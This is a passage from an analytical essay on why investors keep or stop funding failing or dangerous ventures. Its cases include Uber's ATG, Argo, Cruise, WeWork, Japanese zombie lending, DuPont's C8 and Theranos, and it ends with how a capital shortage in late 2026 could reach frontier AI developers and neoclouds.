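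The death did not drive investors away. In August 2018, while ATG's cars were off public roads, Toyota invested $500 million in Uber. Shareholders worried about the cost instead. Axios' *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks* (2019) reports that Uber spent $457 million in 2018 on self-driving cars, flying cars and other technology programs. *SoftBank and Toyota Looking to Invest $1 Billion in Uber Self-Driving Technology* (Dobush, 2019) reports that by March 2019 investors were pressing Uber to spin ATG off or find outside money for it. The next month, Toyota (2019) announced that it, its supplier Denso and the Japanese investor SoftBank would together put $1 billion into ATG, at a valuation of $7.25 billion. Uber kept six of the eight board seats. The Express Tribune reported that ATG had cost more than $1.07 billion since 2016 and earned no meaningful revenue. The Information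 put the total at about $2.5 billion by September 2020.

Then the pandemic halved Uber's ride business. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said in the company's *Q4 2020 Earnings Call* (2021) that he wanted to concentrate on rides and deliveries and break even in 2021. ATG and the other technology programs lost $72 million in the last quarter of 2020, about a sixth of Uber's total adjusted loss.

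Uber had to invest a substantial sum to get rid of ATG. According to Uber's *Form 8-K* (2020), the start-up Aurora took over the unit, and Uber invested $400 million in Aurora and received about 26 percent of its shares. The $400 million would have covered about 17 months of ATG's losses at the latest rate. But it was not purely a stopping cost. *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020) gave a valuation of $10 billion for the enlarged company, which made Uber's stake worth $2.6 billion on paper. The deal valued ATG itself at $4 billion, 45 percent less than the year before, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020).

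ATG lasted more than two and a half years after Herzberg's death, and it ended because it was failing. The death probably contributed, since it stopped ATG's road testing for nine months and limited it to low speeds for at least another year. But ATG had no prospect of early profits even before the crash, and Uber gave it up only when the rest of the company was also short of money.

### Ford and Volkswagen close Argo

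Engineers grade self-driving systems by how much they leave to the driver. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the driver can look away but must take over when asked, and at Level 4 the car needs no driver within a defined area. Argo was developing a Level 4 system. Ford had committed $1 billion to the company in 2017, and in June 2020 Volkswagen disclosed a $2.6 billion investment, much of it in the form of its own self-driving subsidiary.

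On 26 October 2022, the two companies stopped funding the venture. Announcing the decision, Ford (2022) estimated that the industry had put more than $100 billion into Level 4 and said that nobody had "defined a profitable business model at scale". Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said he no longer expected a sudden breakthrough. He wanted to spend the money on Level 2 and Level 3 systems, which Ford could sell to millions of drivers much sooner. Ford wrote down the value of its stake by $2.7 billion, which gave it a net loss of $827 million for the quarter. Volkswagen Group wrote down €1.9 billion, and like Ford's charge, this was for money already spent.

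Ford could afford to keep funding Argo. Its *F Q3 2022 Earnings Call* (2022) gives its cash as $32 billion. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, a funder with that much cash finds it hard to refuse another instalment, but only if finishing the project is still worth the extra money. Ford had concluded that Argo would need money for many more years, had no clear idea when it would be repaid, and expected a better return elsewhere.

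The lack of outside investment also influenced Ford. Eighteen months earlier Argo had considered selling shares to the public, but by October 2022 it could not find new investors. Fortune (2022) reports that shares in companies such as Aurora had fallen about 80 percent that year. Farley listed access to public markets among his reasons for withdrawing. Ford might have waited longer if others had been willing to share the cost.

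No accident or regulator forced Ford and Volkswagen's decision, but safety still affected the cost. Farley said that Level 4 would need breakthroughs in software that could drive more safely than a person in complicated cities, and the two companies were unwilling to keep paying until those breakthroughs came.

Unlike Ford, which withdrew, GM decided that autumn to increase its investment in Cruise (Lienert and White, 2022). CBS News reported that GM expected $1 billion of revenue from Cruise in 2025.

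### What Cruise did not tell regulators

GM bought Cruise in 2016 and later brought in SoftBank, Honda and Microsoft as investors. In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission let Cruise charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet there while the department investigated.

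On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misread the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise staff met regulators the next day. By then more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to a review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and published in January 2024. The staff played a video of the accident but did not mention the dragging, and a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing that part. The review found no plan to deceive, but it described poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. The Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency and received the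 full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise disputed this account of what it had shown the department.

On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers in California. It said that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and in December Cruise dismissed nine other executives and about a quarter of its staff. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the accident.

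Losing permission to operate did Cruise far more damage than the penalties it received. Those from the state commission, the federal road-safety regulator and the prosecutors came to about $2.1 million. Cruise lost that much about every seven hours in 2023, when its adjusted loss was $2.7 billion.

### The regulator's part and the budget's part

Cruise survived the suspension, which covered only driverless cars in one state and let it apply for reinstatement. GM cut spending but put in another $850 million in June 2024, and Cruise resumed testing with safety drivers in Arizona and Texas. GM ended the robotaxi program on 10 December 2024, almost 14 months after the suspension, having spent more than $10 billion. It cited an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand, and it expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

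GM withdrew for financial reasons that the suspension had helped create. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, grew from about 10,000 rides a week in the spring of 2023 to more than 150,000 by the end of October 2024. Cruise carried no paying passengers for the second half of that period. The market had become more competitive partly because the regulator had removed Cruise from it, after Cruise hid the worst part of the accident.

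Argo is the best evidence that GM might have stopped anyway. Ford faced similar costs and a similar wait for profit, and it gave up two years earlier without an accident. But GM had seen the same costs in 2022 and chosen to spend more. The suspension probably affected when Cruise ended, but it ended because GM was unwilling to pay for several more years of losses. Cruise was failing commercially and had put the public in danger. Its concealment made regulators much less willing to give it another chance.

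### Where the engineers and their work went

Aurora acquired the ATG subsidiary, including its software, patents and staff. Smart Cities Dive (2020) reported that ATG's 1,200 staff would triple Aurora's workforce. Aurora was focusing on trucks first and passenger cars later, and it began running driverless trucks in Texas in 2025.

Wessling (2022), in *Ford CEO gives insight into Argo AI's shutdown*, reports that Ford and Volkswagen would divide Argo between them and offer jobs to many of its more than 2,000 employees. Patent records now list both companies as owners of Argo inventions. Ford put about 550 former Argo staff into a subsidiary called Latitude AI, which works on driver assistance. Argo's founders, Bryan Salesky and Peter Rander, started a self-driving truck company with money from SoftBank. Volkswagen continued with other suppliers. Reuters' *Volkswagen no longer investing in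 self-driving startup Argo AI* (2022) names Bosch and the Chinese company Horizon Robotics, and Volkswagen chose the Israeli company Mobileye for its electric van.

GM bought out Cruise's remaining outside investors and kept the company's software and patents. In February 2025 GM dismissed about half of Cruise's staff and moved most of the others to work on its own driver-assistance system. It plans to sell a car in 2028 that lets drivers take their eyes off the road on motorways.

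Much of the work therefore moved from cars without drivers to cars that sometimes need one. These cars are easier to sell but not obviously safer. A driver with little to do stops paying attention, as the NTSB found in Tempe, and Ford and GM cannot discipline customers for looking at their phones as they could employees.

### Robotaxis in 2026

Waymo is the largest operator in the United States. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six metropolitan areas and 15 million rides in 2025. Amazon's subsidiary Zoox carries passengers in Las Vegas and San Francisco. Tesla began a service in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars, and in January 2026 it started offering some rides without them. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, and Pony.ai and WeRide each had fleets of about 1,000 robotaxis by early 2026.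 Uber now offers rides in Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta, so it sells robotaxi trips without paying to develop the technology.

Waymo's safety record looks much better than that of human drivers. The company calculated that, over 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, its cars had about 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had on the same roads. The comparison is Waymo's own, though its researchers have published earlier versions in peer-reviewed journals. The distance is too short to show much about deaths. About 1.26 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so one would expect only one or two deaths over that distance even with human drivers. Waymo has also had failures that few careful drivers would repeat. In December 2025 it recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars after some of them had illegally passed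 stopped school buses, and in January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

Google started working on self-driving cars in 2009, and Alphabet has paid for the work through every downturn that ended a rival, partly because Waymo was a small expense for such a profitable company. Cruise's loss in 2023 equaled 18 percent of what GM's other businesses earned that year. Alphabet's experimental companies, including Waymo, lost $4.4 billion in 2024, which equaled about 4 percent of what the rest of Alphabet earned. Alphabet has shared the cost of Waymo with outside investors since 2020. In February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion from Alphabet and others, at a valuation of $126 billion.

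However, a rich parent company does not keep every venture. Alphabet closed Makani, which made flying wind turbines, in 2020 and Loon, which provided internet access from balloons, in 2021. Waymo also had better results than Argo or ATG, and its growing number of rides gave outsiders a reason to invest. Alphabet's wealth gave Waymo time to produce those results. It is also an open question whether the cloud companies that now support AI developers will give them enough time.

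After Uber, Ford and GM withdrew, subsidiaries and divisions of very large companies made up most of the American robotaxi business, while China still has several competing operators. Investors and parent companies did not reliably abandon the most dangerous ventures first. Investors put $1 billion into ATG a year after one of its cars killed someone, and Ford closed Argo even though its cars had killed no one. California's regulator did act because of danger, and took Cruise's driverless cars off the road within a month of the accident. That suspension helped persuade GM to quit, but Alphabet could wait out a similar one much more easily.

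## When investors keep paying for failing or harmful ventures

Investors can refuse a venture more money at almost any time, yet they sometimes keep funding one that will never repay them. They may also stay in a harmful venture because it is profitable and other people bear the harm. Better accounts would help investors who are backing a failing company, but wouldn't protect the neighbours of a profitable and dangerous one, whose investors may already know its finances well. Even a fatal accident does not always deter investors. Uber raised $1 billion for its self-driving unit after the death in Tempe.

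### Venture capitalists and their weak companies

Staged financing should end weak ventures early, because investors can decide before each round whether to continue. Suppose an investor pays 10 for a trial that has a 20 percent chance of going well. If it does, investing another 30 will produce a company worth 100, a gain of 70. If it goes badly, investing another 30 will produce a company worth only 10, a loss of 20. An investor who stops after bad news has an expected gain of 14 (20 percent of 70), or 4 after paying for the trial. An investor who always continues has an expected loss of 2 on the second stage, or 12 including the trial.

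Venture capital firms seem to find it hard to stop funding failing companies. Guler (2007), in *Throwing good money after bad?*, studied how American firms make these decisions and then analysed their investments from 1989 to 2004. The more rounds a firm had taken part in, the less likely it was to end the investment, even though expected returns fell from round to round. This could be partly reasonable, because the worst companies fail early and investors accept lower returns in later rounds, which are less risky. But Guler also found that internal politics and pressure from co-investors and limited partners (the institutions whose money the firms invest) could influence the decision. McGrath (2007), a colleague who summarised the research in *Venture Capitalists may not be so good at stopping failing projects*, also points to a reluctance to admit defeat and too much attention to sunk costs.

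An investor can also gain by continuing to fund a venture that loses money. Venture capital firms usually invest in groups, so a firm that abandons its partners in one deal may have trouble finding partners for the next. Research described by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2017) found that firms that had abandoned their co-investors had more trouble forming groups with those co-investors' other partners. If another $5 million will return only $4 million, a firm may still invest it to keep goodwill worth more than $1 million. Such payments are still often a mistake. In AVC's *MBA Mondays Reblog* (2015), the venture capitalist who writes the blog admitted that most of the follow-on investments he had made to protect earlier ones were marginal or outright bad.

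Signs of failure are also hard to interpret. In *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options* (2007), Guler found that an investment firm's experience and its distance from the company helped explain how it handled unsuccessful investments, but not successful ones. She concluded that signs of failure are more ambiguous than signs of progress. In *Inside Rounds and VC Returns* (2015), Rhodes-Kropf reports that companies whose latest funding round came only from existing investors failed more often and returned less money, which makes such a round a useful warning sign.

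### SoftBank and WeWork

A very rich investor can keep funding a venture without persuading any outsider. WeWork, an American company, rented buildings on long leases and let the space as offices on much shorter terms. The Japanese group SoftBank and its Vision Fund, which had about $100 billion to invest, committed $4.4 billion to WeWork in 2017. Late in 2018 SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, was considering another $16 billion. The Saudi and Emirati state funds that had supplied much of the Vision Fund's money objected. Theirs was the first serious call for restraint to become public. In January 2019 SoftBank invested $2 billion instead, valuing WeWork at $47 billion.

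That price mostly reflected SoftBank's own judgment. In the summer of 2019, WeWork prepared to sell shares to the public, which meant publishing its accounts. It had lost $1.9 billion in 2018 on revenue of $1.8 billion, and it owed about $47 billion in future rent. Investors would not pay close to SoftBank's price, and WeWork called off the sale in September with weeks of cash left.

SoftBank then agreed to a rescue worth up to $9.5 billion, including $5 billion of loans, as Dewatripont and Maskin's model would predict for a funder with so much cash. The rescue may not have been a case of the sunk-cost fallacy, since a sudden bankruptcy would have destroyed whatever value WeWork still had, and nobody in October 2019 could have known that a pandemic would soon empty its offices. The earlier investments are harder to defend. That November, Son said his judgment had been poor and he had overlooked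 the faults of WeWork's founder, Adam Neumann.

SoftBank had lost well over $10 billion on WeWork by the time the company filed for bankruptcy on 6 November 2023. WeWork failed because it could not afford its rent and debts, not because its business was dangerous.

### Japanese banks and insolvent borrowers

Lenders can also keep failing companies alive because they are short of money themselves. Japanese share prices fell roughly 60 percent within three years of their 1989 peak, and commercial land lost about half its value in the decade after 1992. Many companies could not repay their banks, and the property securing their loans had lost much of its value. *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap, 2008) examines why the banks kept lending to them.

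International rules required each bank to hold a minimum amount of capital, and admitting a loss reduced that capital. A bank that classified a loan as at risk usually had to set aside 70 percent of its value. If the bank restructured the loan, for instance by cutting the interest, it had to set aside at most 15 percent. On a loan of 100, classifying it as at risk therefore usually meant setting aside at least 55 more than restructuring it. Many banks preferred to keep lending and hope that the borrower would recover or the government would bail it out. The government also pressed banks to lend more to small and medium-sized companies. Because the government guaranteed deposits, taxpayers were liable for much of the eventual loss, so private lending now had a soft budget constraint.

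Banks didn't want to draw attention to these loans, so Caballero and colleagues looked for them in companies' interest payments. They calculated the least interest that the highest-quality borrowers could have paid on the same debts, and assumed that any company paying less was receiving help. By the early 2000s, about 30 percent of the listed companies they studied, holding about 15 percent of the assets, were paying less than this minimum. The true share may have been higher, because the method misses companies that banks helped by lending them money at normal rates to repay older loans.

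The surviving companies also hurt healthy competitors by keeping prices low and wages high. Caballero and colleagues estimated that, depending on the industry, healthy companies invested 4 to 36 percent less each year than they would have if the share of insolvent companies had stayed at its historical average. These estimates are extrapolations from a statistical model, but they suggest that the cost of continuing to lend to insolvent companies can be much larger than the money lent.

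Caballero and colleagues also cite research by Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren, who found that banks were more likely to increase lending to poorly performing firms when the banks' own finances were weak. A funder that is too financially weak to admit its losses may therefore keep paying, much as American governments put off closing agencies when deficits were high.

### Owners who can lose only their stake

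Shareholders have limited liability, so they do not have to pay more than their stake for damage to outsiders. Suppose the owners of a venture have 10 at stake and will gain 5 from running it, but there is a 1 percent chance of an accident that does 10,000 in damage.

| | Owners | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the venture | 5 | 5 |
| Loss if the accident happens | 10 | 10,000 |
| Expected loss | 0.1 | 100 |
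| Expected result | 4.9 | −95 |

The owners should go ahead if they care only about money, and society should stop them. They would still go ahead if the chance of an accident were 40 percent, because their expected loss would be only 4. If the chance were 1 percent, the risk would outweigh the gain only if they had more than 500 at stake. A lender with a claim on the company's property may worry even less than the owners, since it is usually paid before accident victims in a bankruptcy.

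In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that companies and people take too few precautions and engage too much in risky activities when they are too poor to pay for the harm they cause. They also have little reason to buy liability insurance, because much of it would cover damages they could never have paid.

Governments can require insurance, but too little cover may not stop a harmful venture. If the owners in the example had to buy 100 of cover, a fair premium would be 1 and they would still expect to gain 3.9. Full cover would cost about 100, and they would abandon the venture. Shavell also pointed out that insurance can make people less careful if the insurer cannot observe their precautions and adjust the premium.

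### DuPont and C8

DuPont could afford to pay for a great deal of harm, but it still had a financial reason to pollute. From 1951 to 2013, the American chemical company used PFOA, which it called C8, to make the non-stick coating Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. C8 does not break down in nature and accumulates in human blood. In 1981, DuPont monitored the babies of seven exposed workers and found that two had eye or nostril defects. It moved women out of the C8 unit but did not warn the public.

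In 1984 DuPont learned that C8 had reached local drinking water. Its executives met to consider giving up the chemical, incinerating the waste, or continuing as before. They chose to continue, and they doubled production. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used the memo of that meeting and other internal documents to calculate what each choice was worth to shareholders.

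According to the memo, profits of $100 million to $200 million a year were at risk. Shapira and Zingales assumed these profits would last until 2013 and grow with inflation, and valued them at about $1.1 billion in 1984, using a discount rate of about 17 percent. An incinerator would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in all at a discount rate of 5.6 percent after inflation. The table gives their results in millions of 1984 dollars.

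| Choice in 1984 | Value to DuPont if never caught | Value to DuPont if caught | Further health costs to neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop using C8 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Continue with an incinerator | about 1,081 | about 1,081 | small, if it worked |
| Continue without one | about 1,100 | about 1,000 | at least 369 |

The estimate of health costs is deliberately low. It covers only six diseases among 70,000 people in the nearest water districts and leaves out environmental damage. Even by this estimate, the incinerator would have prevented harm worth about 20 times its cost.

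DuPont eventually paid more than $1.1 billion in fines, settlements and medical programs, most of it in 2005 and 2017. At the 9.8 percent interest rate the calculation uses, investing about $31 million in 1984 would have covered the $670 million DuPont paid in 2017, and about $100 million would have covered all the payments. Using C8 would therefore have been profitable even if DuPont had been certain to pay, although the incinerator would then have been the better choice. Leaving out the incinerator made sense for shareholders only if they thought the chance of paying was below about 19 percent (18.8 ÷ 100).

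Two adjustments lower that threshold to about 11 percent. First, running the incinerator forever would cost almost $19 million, so the estimate seems to include years after DuPont stopped using C8. Without those years, the cost is about $15 million. Second, in 2023 DuPont and two companies it had spun off agreed to pay American water systems almost $1.2 billion more over C8 and related chemicals, which adds about $31 million when discounted at the same interest rate.

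Shapira and Zingales think DuPont's chance of being caught looked very small in 1984. Its critics were later lucky in several ways, including finding a lawyer who knew the chemical industry from having defended it, careless emails by DuPont's lawyers, and a new West Virginia legal rule that let exposed people sue for medical monitoring before they fell ill. The victims' lawyers then used settlement money to fund a health study of about 65,000 people. If each of these four events had a 50 percent chance, the chance of all four would be only about 6 percent. The total probability of a large penalty was higher, because other lawyers or other evidence might also have led to one.

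No document proves that the executives made this calculation. The 1984 memo records a consensus that C8 was not a health hazard at low levels, and Shapira and Zingales accept that the documents do not clearly show a conscious decision to harm people. But in 1991 DuPont's executives refused to pay for a study of C8's effects and decided to "do the study after we are sued".

The main American law on chemicals, passed in 1976, made this easier by exempting chemicals already in use from review and relying largely on companies to report dangers themselves. The executives did not suffer personally either. By the time C8 was in the news, those from the 1980s had died, had retired or were not mentioned in the coverage. DuPont did eventually stop using C8 because of its danger, 29 years after the executives' meeting, under a phase-out agreed with the US Environmental Protection Agency in 2006.

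### Theranos

Investors may not know about a hazard. Theranos, an American company that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, said it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. It raised more than $700 million, and by 2014 investors valued it at about $9 billion. But its own device could do only about a dozen tests, not all of them reliably, and the company secretly used other manufacturers' machines for most of the rest. Investors could have refused each round, but the company gave them false information. Funds that specialised in medical technology mostly did not invest, and much of the money came from wealthy families with no expertise in the field.

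Some Theranos employees knew more than its investors did. John Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood* (2018) recounts that the finance chief objected to misleading demonstrations in 2006 and lost his job. In 2014 a young employee, Tyler Shultz, complained to Holmes about failed quality checks. Carreyrou exposed the problems in the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2015. Federal inspectors then found that the company's California laboratory was putting patients in immediate jeopardy, and in July 2016 regulators revoked its licence. Theranos threw out two years of results from its own device.

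Even after this, the investment firm Fortress agreed in December 2017 to lend Theranos up to $100 million, secured by the company's patents. Theranos closed in September 2018 when it ran out of money. It was both failing and dangerous because its tests did not work, and regulators' concern for patients was a major reason it closed. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients.

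Theranos put its customers at risk, so the business collapsed once they and its partners learned the truth. DuPont put its neighbours at risk, and they had no such power because Teflon would have sold just as well if all of them had stopped buying it.

### When danger does drive capital away

Disclosure, insurance and lawsuits can turn harm to outsiders into a cost for investors. Before the first commercial reactors, American manufacturers and utilities warned that they would not risk unlimited claims after an accident. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which capped their liability at $560 million and had the government cover most of that. The companies had an obvious reason to exaggerate, but if they meant what they said, full liability would have kept private money out of nuclear power.

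Better evidence comes from underground fuel tanks, which can leak into drinking water. Until 1995 a state fund in Michigan paid to clean up leaks, so owners of old tanks had little reason to replace them. After that, owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for risky tanks. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), Yin, Kunreuther and White estimated that the change reduced leaks by more than 20 percent. In 1998 a Supreme Court decision gave parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. Akey and Appel found in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) that the affected subsidiaries then increased their toxic emissions by 5 to 9 percent, apparently because they spent less on pollution controls.

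So owners do respond when they have to pay for harm, but a leaking tank is a much easier case than C8. Insurers can inspect a tank, investigators can usually trace the leak, and the clean-up costs little enough for an insurer to cover. For a new hazard, an insurer may have no accident record to base a premium on, and a large enough accident could bankrupt the insurer as well as the owner.

Liability can also move a hazard to another company instead of ending it. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Ringleb and Wiggins found that small companies had multiplied in industries whose workers faced long-term health risks. They attributed this to large companies handing dangerous work to firms with little to lose in court. A large company may also take over a hazard if it is profitable enough. DuPont had bought its C8 from another chemical company, 3M. When 3M announced in the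 early 2000s that it would stop making the chemical, DuPont started making its own.

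## How a shortage of capital would reach frontier AI

Investors who accept a venture's dangers may still stop funding it when money becomes scarce. In the autumn of 2026, this began to look possible for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models and the work of building them. Technology shares fell, some AI companies faced much higher interest rates, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had trouble selling new shares. But in the same weeks its rival Anthropic, which makes Claude, completed the largest share sale in history. So the industry as a whole was not yet in a capital crunch, when investors and lenders refuse to provide new money or charge far more for it.

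### Who pays

Customers cover much more of the cost of frontier AI than they did a year earlier. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. It took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025. Its operations roughly broke even. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports a profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, but $94.3 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge, recorded because notes that lenders could convert into Anthropic shares had become more valuable.

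Many of those customers can cut their use with little or no notice, while Anthropic owes much of its computing bill whether or not anyone uses the machines, according to Herrera and Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). By November, Anthropic had signed contracts and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure. It must pay $70.7 billion of this in the year to September 2027. About half the total falls due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). That implies payments averaging about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, while Anthropic takes in $68 billion a year at its third-quarter pace.

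Shareholders have provided money to cover the gap. After its listing closed, Anthropic (2026) announced that the public had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for $93.5 billion, and that several suppliers had bought another $26 billion of shares privately, which brings the total to $119.5 billion. Lower published figures, $81.3 billion without the private sale and $107.3 billion with it, date from before the banks used their option to sell 147 million extra shares. Almost $2 billion went to the founders, who sold some of their own shares, so the company received about $117.6 billion before fees.

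Anthropic already had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. With the new money, it could probably get through two years without selling more shares. But if its revenue also stopped growing, the computing contracts would eventually use up its cash.

The suppliers that bought Anthropic shares include Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which design AI chips, and Google and Microsoft, which rent out computing. They will get some of their investment back when Anthropic pays them for chips and computing. *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) describes Amazon as Anthropic's investor, lender, supplier, sales channel, customer and competitor. A supplier has more reason than an ordinary shareholder to keep a customer alive. But if spending on AI falls, the supplier loses income just when the customer needs help.

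OpenAI depends much more on new money.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $33.2 billion in nine months of 2026 | $35 billion forecast for 2026 |
| Latest quarterly operating loss | $0.6 billion | about $13.5 billion |
| Latest fundraising | $117.6 billion | about $11 billion by 6 November |
| Planned spending on computing | $900.9 billion in contracts and leases | about $1.4 trillion announced in 2025 |

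OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the $1.4 trillion figure in November 2025 and said it covered eight years. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* reports that critics question how much of OpenAI's spending is binding, so the figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's. OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027.

Much of the computing belongs to hyperscalers, very large cloud-computing companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They have long paid for data centres out of profits from shopping, software and advertising. In the third quarter of 2026, though, their capital spending exceeded the cash from their operations, according to Goldman Sachs figures in UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*, so they had to use savings or borrow. The bank estimated that they had issued $296 billion of debt so far that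 year.

Lenders also finance chips that AI companies rent. AI Central (2026) describes a $63 billion fund, organised by banks and the investment firm Blackstone, that will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. The lenders will therefore also depend on Anthropic's customers, even though they own no shares in the company.

### October to December 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, reached a record on 6 October. By 23 October it had fallen about 6 percent, as investors questioned whether the hyperscalers would ever earn enough from their data centres. By 19 November it was more than 11 percent below its early-October level, according to KRCU's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026).

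Lenders worried most about CoreWeave, a neocloud, which is a newer kind of company that borrows to buy AI chips and rents them out. When investors sell a company's bonds, their price falls and their yield, the return a new buyer would earn, rises. The yield is roughly the interest rate the company would have to pay to borrow again. Lenders can also insure against a default by buying a credit default swap. Traders quote its price in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point of the insured debt per year.

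| 2026 | Yield on CoreWeave's bonds | Price of default insurance |
|---|---|---|
| June, when issued | under 10% | – |
| 13–14 October | 15% | 1,130 points |
| Early November | above 16% | 1,289 points |
| 25 November | 17.9% | 1,314 points |
| Early December | 16.7% | – |

The October figures come from Protos (2026) and those for 25 November from AktienCheck's *KI-Schulden* (2026). The 25 November yield is for bonds due in 2031, while the others are for bonds due in 2032. At 1,314 points, insuring $1 million of CoreWeave's debt cost $131,400 a year, compared with about $9,400 for the same amount of debt from Google's parent, Alphabet.

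One calculation from the swap price put CoreWeave's chance of default at 68 percent. That is probably too high, because sellers of this insurance charge for taking the risk as well as for the expected loss. The swaps also trade so rarely that a few trades can move the price. On Polymarket, a betting site, the odds that CoreWeave would go bankrupt by 2029 were 28 percent.

OpenAI's difficulty raising money became public over the same weeks. In March it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. In September it asked investors for $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, and by the end of October it had lowered this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. It collected about $11 billion on 6 November, according to Al Bayan's *«أوبن إيه آي» تواجه صعوبة في جمع 20 مليار دولار*. On 1 December the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was still looking for the rest (cited in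 Stephan, 2026, *Finanzierungsprobleme werfen Fragen zum OpenAI-IPO auf*). An adviser to wealthy families said that none of his clients wanted to invest, which had never happened before with an AI developer.

Investors objected partly to the price, since even the lower valuation was almost 50% higher than the one in March. They also distrusted OpenAI's figures. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in September the company put its annualised revenue at $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than the figure it had given investors a month earlier.

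Anthropic's shares rose 17 percent on their first day of trading, 19 November, and fell 8.5 percent on the second. That left them about 7 percent above the offer price, but the listing set off a wider sell-off in AI shares, according to The Straits Times' *China's next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026). Investors had just put $119.5 billion into Anthropic, and some may have sold other AI shares to raise the money.

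Lending continued throughout. Goldman Sachs counted five AI-related bond sales worth $67 billion in the days after 29 October. By early December, AI-related borrowing for the year had passed $500 billion, according to a Reuters analysis summarised in *CoreWeave Anleihen* (2026). Even CoreWeave could borrow if it offered collateral. At the start of December its banks were arranging a $4.3 billion loan at about 7 to 7.5 percent, less than half the yield on its ordinary bonds.

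Danger contributed at most indirectly to the autumn's losses. Landymore mentions fear of stricter regulation after the Democrats won the midterm elections, and Goldman Sachs estimated that local bans on building could affect 45 percent of planned American data-centre capacity. But Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, 2026), and investors still ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer.

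### Who would run short first

Neoclouds would probably run short of capital first, because they have to buy chips long before their customers finish paying for them. CoreWeave expected revenue of about $13 billion in 2026 and capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion. Nearly $11 billion of its debt falls due in 2027, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes, and it had $5.7 billion of unused credit at the end of September. In the third quarter it paid $846 million in net interest, four times its operating income. Its management says it has enough money for the coming year, but its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November that it would not issue more unsecured debt at current rates.

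CoreWeave plans to rely on loans like the one for $4.3 billion instead. Meta's rent repays the lenders, who can seize the chips if CoreWeave stops paying, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta*. Borrowing the same amount at the 16.7 percent yield on its ordinary bonds would cost about $400 million more a year. So lenders will still fund data centres if a rich company has promised to rent them. A neocloud whose main tenant is an unprofitable AI developer can't offer lenders that assurance. If OpenAI ran short of money, the companies that rent computing to it would find borrowing harder within weeks.

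The shortage would next reach AI developers without profits. They can sell shares at a lower price, borrow, or spend less. OpenAI has no rating from a major credit agency, which makes its debt expensive, and it has postponed its stock-market listing to 2027. A developer with few customers would be in a worse position than OpenAI, which says it has nearly 100 million paying subscribers. Chinese developers face some of the same pressure. Shares in Z.AI fell more than 85 percent from their June peak, although DeepSeek was reportedly close to raising more than it had planned.

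Anthropic could keep operating longer without new capital because it raised so much before it needed the money. Outside shareholders could only refuse to buy more shares. They could not order the company to cut spending, because its seven founders together control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters.

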